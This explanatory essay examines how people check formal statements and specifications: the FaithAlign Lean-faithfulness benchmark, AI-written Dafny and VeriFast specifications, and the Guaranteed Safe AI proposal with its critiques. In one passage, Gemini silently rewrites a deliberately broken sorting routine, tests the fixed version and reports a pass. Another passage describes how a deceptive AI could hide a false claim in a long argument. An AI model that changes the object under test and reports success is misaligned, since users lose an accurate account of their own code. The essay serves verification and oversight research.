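Feng and colleagues built the FaithAlign benchmark to test whether models can find the fault in a statement, not only tell that it has one. It has 460 pairs, each containing an ordinary definition or theorem and its Lean version, with the surrounding text and definitions needed to understand them. Four experts divided the pairs into 4,982 links. Each link has a label, faithful or unfaithful, and usually connects an English phrase with the Lean that expresses it. If a condition is missing from the Lean, its link has no Lean part. About a quarter of the links involve the surrounding text or an unstated assumption. Of the 460 pairs, 296 contain at least one fault.

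GPT-6 Astra, the best at finding faults of the eight models tested, gave the right overall verdict 93.1% of the time, averaged over faithful and unfaithful pairs. But it found every fault in only 34.3% of the faulty pairs, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more faults. In pairs with exactly two, it found only one 68% of the time, compared with the 48% expected if it had found each independently. It may have stopped checking after finding one reason to reject the statement. A user who repairs a fault that a model reports should therefore ask it to check the whole statement again.

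This kind of check is a small piece of factored cognition. Each link is a node, and the division into phrases is a decomposition choice. The judgements are in ordinary language, and no program can confirm them. The check also shares the weaknesses of factored cognition. Most of the faults the models missed were in links they never made, so the check never included the relevant question. In about a third of the cases where the models failed to match an expert's link, they had merged several links into one. They did worst on links to the surrounding text, which resembles the trouble Ought had with evidence scattered through a film review.

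The models also filled gaps with their own assumptions. For 85 statements, Feng and colleagues removed the context needed to tell whether the Lean version is faithful. GPT-6 Astra recognized only 28.2% of these as impossible to decide. But when the researchers supplied context for each possible reading, it nearly always gave the right verdict for both. So it could judge each reading but usually assumed one without recognizing the ambiguity, as did the judges who read "the same items" as sets or as counts.

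Human experts also disagree about some links, although they seem to agree more than Ought's judges, who disagreed widely about the same step. After a second expert revised each pair in FaithAlign, the links and labels still overlapped by 81.9% with the first version.

However, the factored judgement is much smaller than before. A pair has about 11 links on average and never more than 34, while the argument behind a theorem can have thousands of steps. Several people can check all the links in an afternoon and discuss any they disagree on. An AI that wants to mislead them has few places to hide a fault, unlike in an obfuscated argument, where it can hide one false claim among a thousand true ones.

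This advantage shrinks when the statement depends on many new definitions. If each of the Liquid Tensor Experiment's 1,000 definitions had 11 links, readers would have about 11,000 phrases to match. The test theorems reduce this number. Once Lean has confirmed that a definition has a property only the right object can have, readers can match the phrases of that property and skip the definitions beneath it.

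### A thousand readers for a million lines

In a forum discussion about AI safety, a commenter passed on a more direct proposal for combining the two methods. Given a hypothetical million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the proof assistant Coq, someone would cut it into 1,000 segments of 1,000 lines and send each to a different expert, who would try to make sense of it. The commenter guessed that this would give two or three times as much assurance as blindly trusting the software.

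Most of these experts would only repeat the kernel's checks, and less reliably. People need to read only the theorem, the definitions behind it and the list of axioms, as with any Lean proof, along with any code that changes the notation or runs commands while the file compiles. For the Riemann hypothesis, this would probably fit on a page, because the theorem is short and Mathlib already defines the zeta function.

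Cutting the file by line number is also a poor way to divide the work. An expert who receives lines 412,001 to 413,000 may find a strange definition there but can't tell whether the final theorem uses it. Only the expert with the last segment is likely to see the theorem. It would be better to have 20 people read that page independently, and have others write test theorems or run the proof through separate checkers. A second checker is more likely to catch a bug in the kernel than a person reading 1,000 lines of machine-written code.

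The proposal makes more sense for a statement like the one in the Liquid Tensor Experiment. The organizers could give each expert a few definitions, along with the definitions those depend on, and ask for tests as well as a verdict. Someone would still have to judge whether the definitions fit together as the theorem requires.

The commenter thought dividing the reading among many people would be useful mainly when the theorem itself is so intricate that people need AI to help write it down. The commenter knew of no better option in that case, but still found it unsatisfying because no single person would understand what had been proved.

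## Software and physical systems, where the statement itself is long

A theorem about a machine or about software that people use has to describe things outside mathematics, such as a set of brakes or a compiler. Each one gives the user more to read and may be described incorrectly. The description also has to match the actual program or machine, and even in a simple case it may not.

### A correct test of the wrong program

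Some experienced proof engineers gave an early version of Google's Gemini a sorting routine that they had deliberately broken. They asked for a property-based test, which runs a program on many random inputs and checks that every output has a certain property. Gemini wrote the test, but it also rewrote the routine so that it sorted correctly. It then tested the corrected version and reported a pass.

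The same thing can happen with a proof. The earlier sorting program was already in Lean, but most software is in languages such as Python or C, so somebody has to translate it first, and the theorem is about the translation. If an AI finds the original too complicated, it may write a simpler program and prove that one correct. The proof then misses any bug that came from the original's complexity. Engineers often guard against this by running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the results, so the user again depends partly on tests.

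*Verified but Vacuous* (2026), a paper on AI-written Dafny programs, separates three questions: whether the verifier accepts the program, whether the specification is tied to that program, and whether the specification expresses what the user wanted. Gemini's test checked the right property, but for a program the user didn't have.

An assumption can also make a theorem too weak to be useful. Suppose the theorem is that if a program finishes, its output is in ascending order and has the same items as the input. A program that runs forever satisfies this. In a January 2026 essay, the same engineers warn that a proof about a translation from Python may assume that the code terminates, which they think makes the proof basically useless. That seems too harsh for sorting, because a user who has an output knows that the program finished, so the theorem applies to that output. But they are right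 about a program that has to close a valve within a second, because a proof that assumes the program finishes doesn't show that it will finish in time.

### How far down the description goes

A program in C passes through a compiler, which turns it into instructions for a chip, and the chip may control a machine. The engineers ask how much of this a theorem should cover:

| What the user wants to know | What the statement has to describe |
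|---|---|
| The C program computes the right answer | The program's task and the meaning of C |
| The chip computes the right answer | Also the compiler's output and the chip's instructions |
| The reactor that the chip controls stays cool enough | Also the sensors, the valves and how the reactor heats up and cools down |

Even an official description of a chip can be wrong. In the Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly accesses the same rows of memory until bits in neighbouring rows flip, which the description doesn't allow for.

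A statement can be shorter if it leaves some details unspecified. If the theorem holds however the compiler rounds numbers, the statement doesn't have to describe the rounding. But the property the user cares about may hold only for some ways of rounding, and then the statement has to specify them. The engineers conclude that a more specific guarantee takes a vastly longer statement, and that reviewing that statement may be as hard as reviewing the code.

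At the same error rate per item, a statement with 200 items is as likely to contain an undetected error as the tree with 200 nodes. A long statement still has an advantage over a tree of that size, because people can reuse its parts. The same formal description of C can be used in every theorem about a C program, so many people have a reason to look for mistakes in it, while a tree about one question may only ever have one reader.

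### How often AI-written specifications are wrong

Users who find long specifications hard to read will be tempted to let an AI write them too. Several studies from 2026 examined AI-written specifications, but they count different things.

In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), models wrote specifications for 110 Dafny programs and the hints the verifier needs. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote different specifications for the same program in different attempts, and the verifier accepted the program every time. One specification was too weak because it allowed results below −1. The researchers caught such faults with short tests, including examples that a good specification should rule out. If the verifier accepted one of these examples, the model had to try again. With several models and these tests, the system solved 108 of the 110 programs. Users who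 can't read Dafny can often judge an example that shows an input and a result. However, passing the tests doesn't prove that a specification is right.

The models in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* had a harder task, because the program they saw could be faulty. Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a specification that was well-formed and judged consistent with the requirement. Many of the others did no harm, but some let the faulty program pass. These were either too weak or "misled", meaning they described what the faulty program did. Misled specifications made up over half of these cases for each of the three models, and 81.82% for GPT-5.5, though that percentage equals 9 out of 11, so there may have been as few as 11 cases. A stronger model may write fewer weak specifications and still copy a bug, so it's safer to write the specification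 before the model sees any code.

Some errors in AI-written specifications don't matter to the user. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), which used a verifier for C programs, counted 61 errors in loop invariants, which are claims that stay true each time the program repeats a block of code. In about 15 of these errors the invariant was too weak, and in about 12 it was too strong. Loop invariants are part of the proof, like the helper definition `Below` in the sorting example, so a wrong one only makes the proof fail. Contradictory specifications are more dangerous because a program can meet them trivially, but the models wrote few of these.

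An error rate is therefore informative only if it counts faults that the verifier lets through. The closest thing to a general figure still comes from Bursuc and colleagues' sample, in which about a quarter of the specifications were faulty. Those specifications were for short, self-contained programs, and nobody seems to have measured the rate for something as large as a reactor controller.

### A theorem about a car

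The most ambitious proposal for long statements concerns AI systems that act in the physical world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing can't rule out rare or deliberately hidden failures, so AI systems that could do great harm should come with a quantitative guarantee. It has three components:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
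- **Safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a program that shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, either with a proof or with an upper limit on the probability of failure.

The world model and the specification together form the statement, and the verifier serves as the kernel. The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as its outputs pass the verifier's checks.

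One of their examples is a self-driving car. A much simpler version is enough to show where the physical world enters the theorem. A car approaches a stationary obstacle at up to 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and its software decides to brake while the sensor still shows at least 51 metres:

```lean
theorem stops_in_time (v a t shown gap : ℝ)
    (speed : 0 ≤ v ∧ v ≤ 20) (brakes : 5 ≤ a) (delay : t ≤ 0.5)
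    (sensor : shown - 1 ≤ gap) (software : 51 ≤ shown) :
    v * t + v ^ 2 / (2 * a) ≤ gap
```

Here `v` is the car's speed, `t` is the delay before the brakes act, `a` is how much speed they take off per second, and `gap` is the true distance to the obstacle. The car travels `v * t` during the delay and `v ^ 2 / (2 * a)` while braking. These distances add up to at most 10 + 40 = 50 metres, so the theorem is true, and a little algebra proves it.

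| Part of the theorem | What it means | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| `speed` | The car goes no faster than 20 m/s | A faulty speedometer |
| `brakes` | The brakes take off at least 5 m/s every second | Rain or worn tyres |
| `delay` | The brakes act within half a second | A worn part |
| `sensor` | The sensor overstates the distance by at most 1 metre | Fog |
| `software` | The software decides to brake in time | A bug |
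| Last line | The car stops before it reaches the obstacle | An obstacle that moves |

A second theorem, about the program's code, could establish `software`, but any proof of `brakes` would need further assumptions about tyres and roads. The kernel can confirm that 50 metres are enough if `a` is at least 5, but it cannot check whether `a` describes the brakes of any real car. On a wet road where `a` is only 4, the car needs 60 metres and hits the obstacle. The theorem is still true, because it applies only when `a` is at least 5.

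The assumption that the obstacle stays still has no name in the theorem. It is implicit in the last line, which compares the stopping distance with the gap at the moment of the decision, so a reader who checks only the named assumptions will miss it. If the obstacle is a van rolling towards the car at 2 m/s, it covers 9 metres in the 4.5 seconds the car needs to stop, and they collide.

The car in the 2024 paper needs a far longer statement. Its specification is a "rulebook" of ranked rules, and its world model covers the car's other components, everyone and everything nearby, the weather, and people's preferences and objectives. Dalrymple and colleagues expect machine learning to supply parts of this model. They rank world models by how much safety each would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks low, a model that human experts have fully audited ranks higher, and one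 proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics ranks higher still. Even the laws of physics aren't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to measure.

They also give a simple formula for errors in the world model. If the model has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps gives at least a (1 − *ε*)ⁿ chance that the real system meets the specification. The formula for error-free nodes in a tree has the same form, with questions in place of moments in time. If there are ten steps a second and the chance of error at each is estimated at one in a million, which no kernel can confirm, the guarantee is about 96% for an hour and only 3% for 100 hours.

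### Dickson's objection and the reply

Andrew Dickson objects that proofs about physical systems will cover only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world, and only for short periods. Nora Ammann, who also worked on the 2024 paper, quotes and answers this objection in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers formally checked the design of the onboard software, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Dickson also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

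Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used property-based testing tool, makes a similar point in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks the proposal has "just moved [the problem] around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong.

The defenders mainly reply that a world model can be accurate without being exact. In a comment on Dickson's essay, Martinez Suñe points out that the proposal doesn't rely on a failure rate of 0%, since the specification can allow for a small probability of harm. Ammann adds that a model may only set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature, without predicting the temperature. The assumption `5 ≤ a` is also a bound, and a more cautious engineer could lower the 5 to 1 to allow for ice. The car would then need up to 210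 metres to stop and would have to start braking when the sensor shows 211. The guarantee would hold on many more roads, but the car would be nearly useless in a city.

Hatfield-Dodds replied under Ammann's post that it is "risible" to claim that anyone can find limits that are both true and informative. He likes another part of the proposal, a monitor that compares the world with the model while the system runs and hands over to a simpler backup system if they differ. But he thinks the monitor would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That objection doesn't apply to a guarantee that depends on assumptions, because the monitor checks whether the assumptions hold. However, the monitor may detect a false assumption too late. A car measures its brakes by using them, and if it first detects a wet road 50 metres from an obstacle, it can't stop in time.

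A backup also helps when each proof covers only a short period. Ammann describes systems that check only a few steps at a time, verifying only that the backup could still bring everything to safety. For the car, this means repeatedly proving that it can still stop. But every new proof relies on the same world model, so the risk that the model is wrong still builds up over 100 hours, except where the monitor catches the error in time.

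The dispute over machines that make DNA depends heavily on which theorem people have in mind. In the 2024 paper, an AI verifies that the risk of harmful uses of a DNA sequence stays below some limit. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds consider this far beyond current biology. Ammann suggests proving only that none of a virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell, by checking each one against every protein on the cell's surface. This requirement would also rule out some useful gene therapies. It wouldn't cover toxins, which the paper's specification includes, and it assumes that a virus has no other way to do harm. Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the paper, commented under Ammann's post that his earlier proposal with Max Tegmark was simpler still. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine makes nothing else.

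Dickson is right that a proof about a machine depends on claims that only measurement can support, and none of the replies removes that dependence. Such proofs can still be useful. The lander's engineers had one fewer source of failure to worry about, and engineers rely on measured properties of steel when they design bridges. The replies show that the assumptions can be loose limits instead of exact predictions, but not that anyone can find limits for a city street or a human body that are both true and tight enough to be useful. Ammann, who recommends the approach for power grids and supply chains, considers it unsuitable for chatbots or where much depends on what individual people do.

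A working example would be better evidence than further argument, but *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes world models with formal guarantees as still "challenging to construct". The British research agency ARIA has funded work on the proposal in a programme that Dalrymple directed. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) announced that it would expand the programme's mathematical tools instead of investing in specialised AI systems to use them. It now plans to apply the tools to cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. This moves the work closer to software, where less of the statement has to describe the physical world. The change isn't an admission that world models have failed, since ARIA attributes it to the rapid progress of AI and remains convinced of the original vision.

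### Questions that nobody can formalize yet

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. A formal version of this rule would need a definition of harm and a detailed model of what happens to people who follow the advice. Factored cognition can start without either. A judge can ask whether someone could come to harm by following a piece of advice about a medicine, and split that into questions about the dose, the patient's age and the other medicines they take. The judges will probably disagree about borderline cases, but they can still recognize a tenfold overdose.

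No Lean theorem exists for such questions, so the practical alternatives to the tree are usually to test the chatbot or to trust it. The tree may well be better than either, even though errors can occur anywhere in it. For example, one judge may accept a wrong dose, or all of them may forget to ask about pregnancy. Informal judges can also notice things that no formal model includes. Someone deciding whether the self-driving car should go out tonight may remember that it's freezing, even if the list of assumptions doesn't mention ice. But Ought's judges often overlooked missing evidence, so it would be unwise to rely on judges to notice such things.

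### Formal steps on informal premises

The two methods can also handle different parts of the same problem. In the car theorem, the kernel checks the algebra, and judges assess each assumption about the world. They could split the assumption about the brakes into separate questions about tyres, load and rain, and read the test results for each.

The proof then determines which questions the judges must answer. If the AI leaves out the assumption about the delay, the theorem is false and the kernel rejects the proof, whereas in an informal tree people might not notice that the question is missing. This catches only omissions that affect the last line as written, so it doesn't require anyone to ask whether the obstacle moves. It also doesn't make the judges more reliable. If they settle each of the four physical assumptions with a tree of 50 nodes, the user relies on 200 nodes again.

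Other mixed designs put the informal part elsewhere:

| Design | What a program can check | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Car theorem with judged assumptions | The car stops in time if the assumptions hold | The judges' answers, and the meaning of the last line |
| Logical rules that use learned concepts | The car keeps its distance from everything a neural network labels a pedestrian | The network's labels |
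| DNA machine with a list of permitted sequences | The machine's design lets it make only what is on the list | The board's decisions, and that the real machine matches the design |
| Debate with Lean proofs for mathematical sub-claims | The mathematical sub-claims | The rest of the debate, and the translation of each sub-claim into Lean |

The second design, one of the 2024 paper's options for writing specifications, lets people use words such as "pedestrian" that nobody can define in logic. However, the proof does not protect a person whom the network misclassifies as a lamp post. The list of permitted sequences makes the formal statement short again because the list contains all the biology. The board can use any method to decide about each sequence, including a tree of questions.

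Mixed designs can also introduce errors when an answer in ordinary language is turned into a formal assumption. Suppose the judges read that the brakes achieved a deceleration of 5.5 m/s² in tests, and agree that they manage "at least 5". If 5.5 was the average, some stops may have been well below 5, but the theorem applies only if every stop reaches at least 5. The kernel will accept the proof either way, and each judge can cite a test report that supports the answer.
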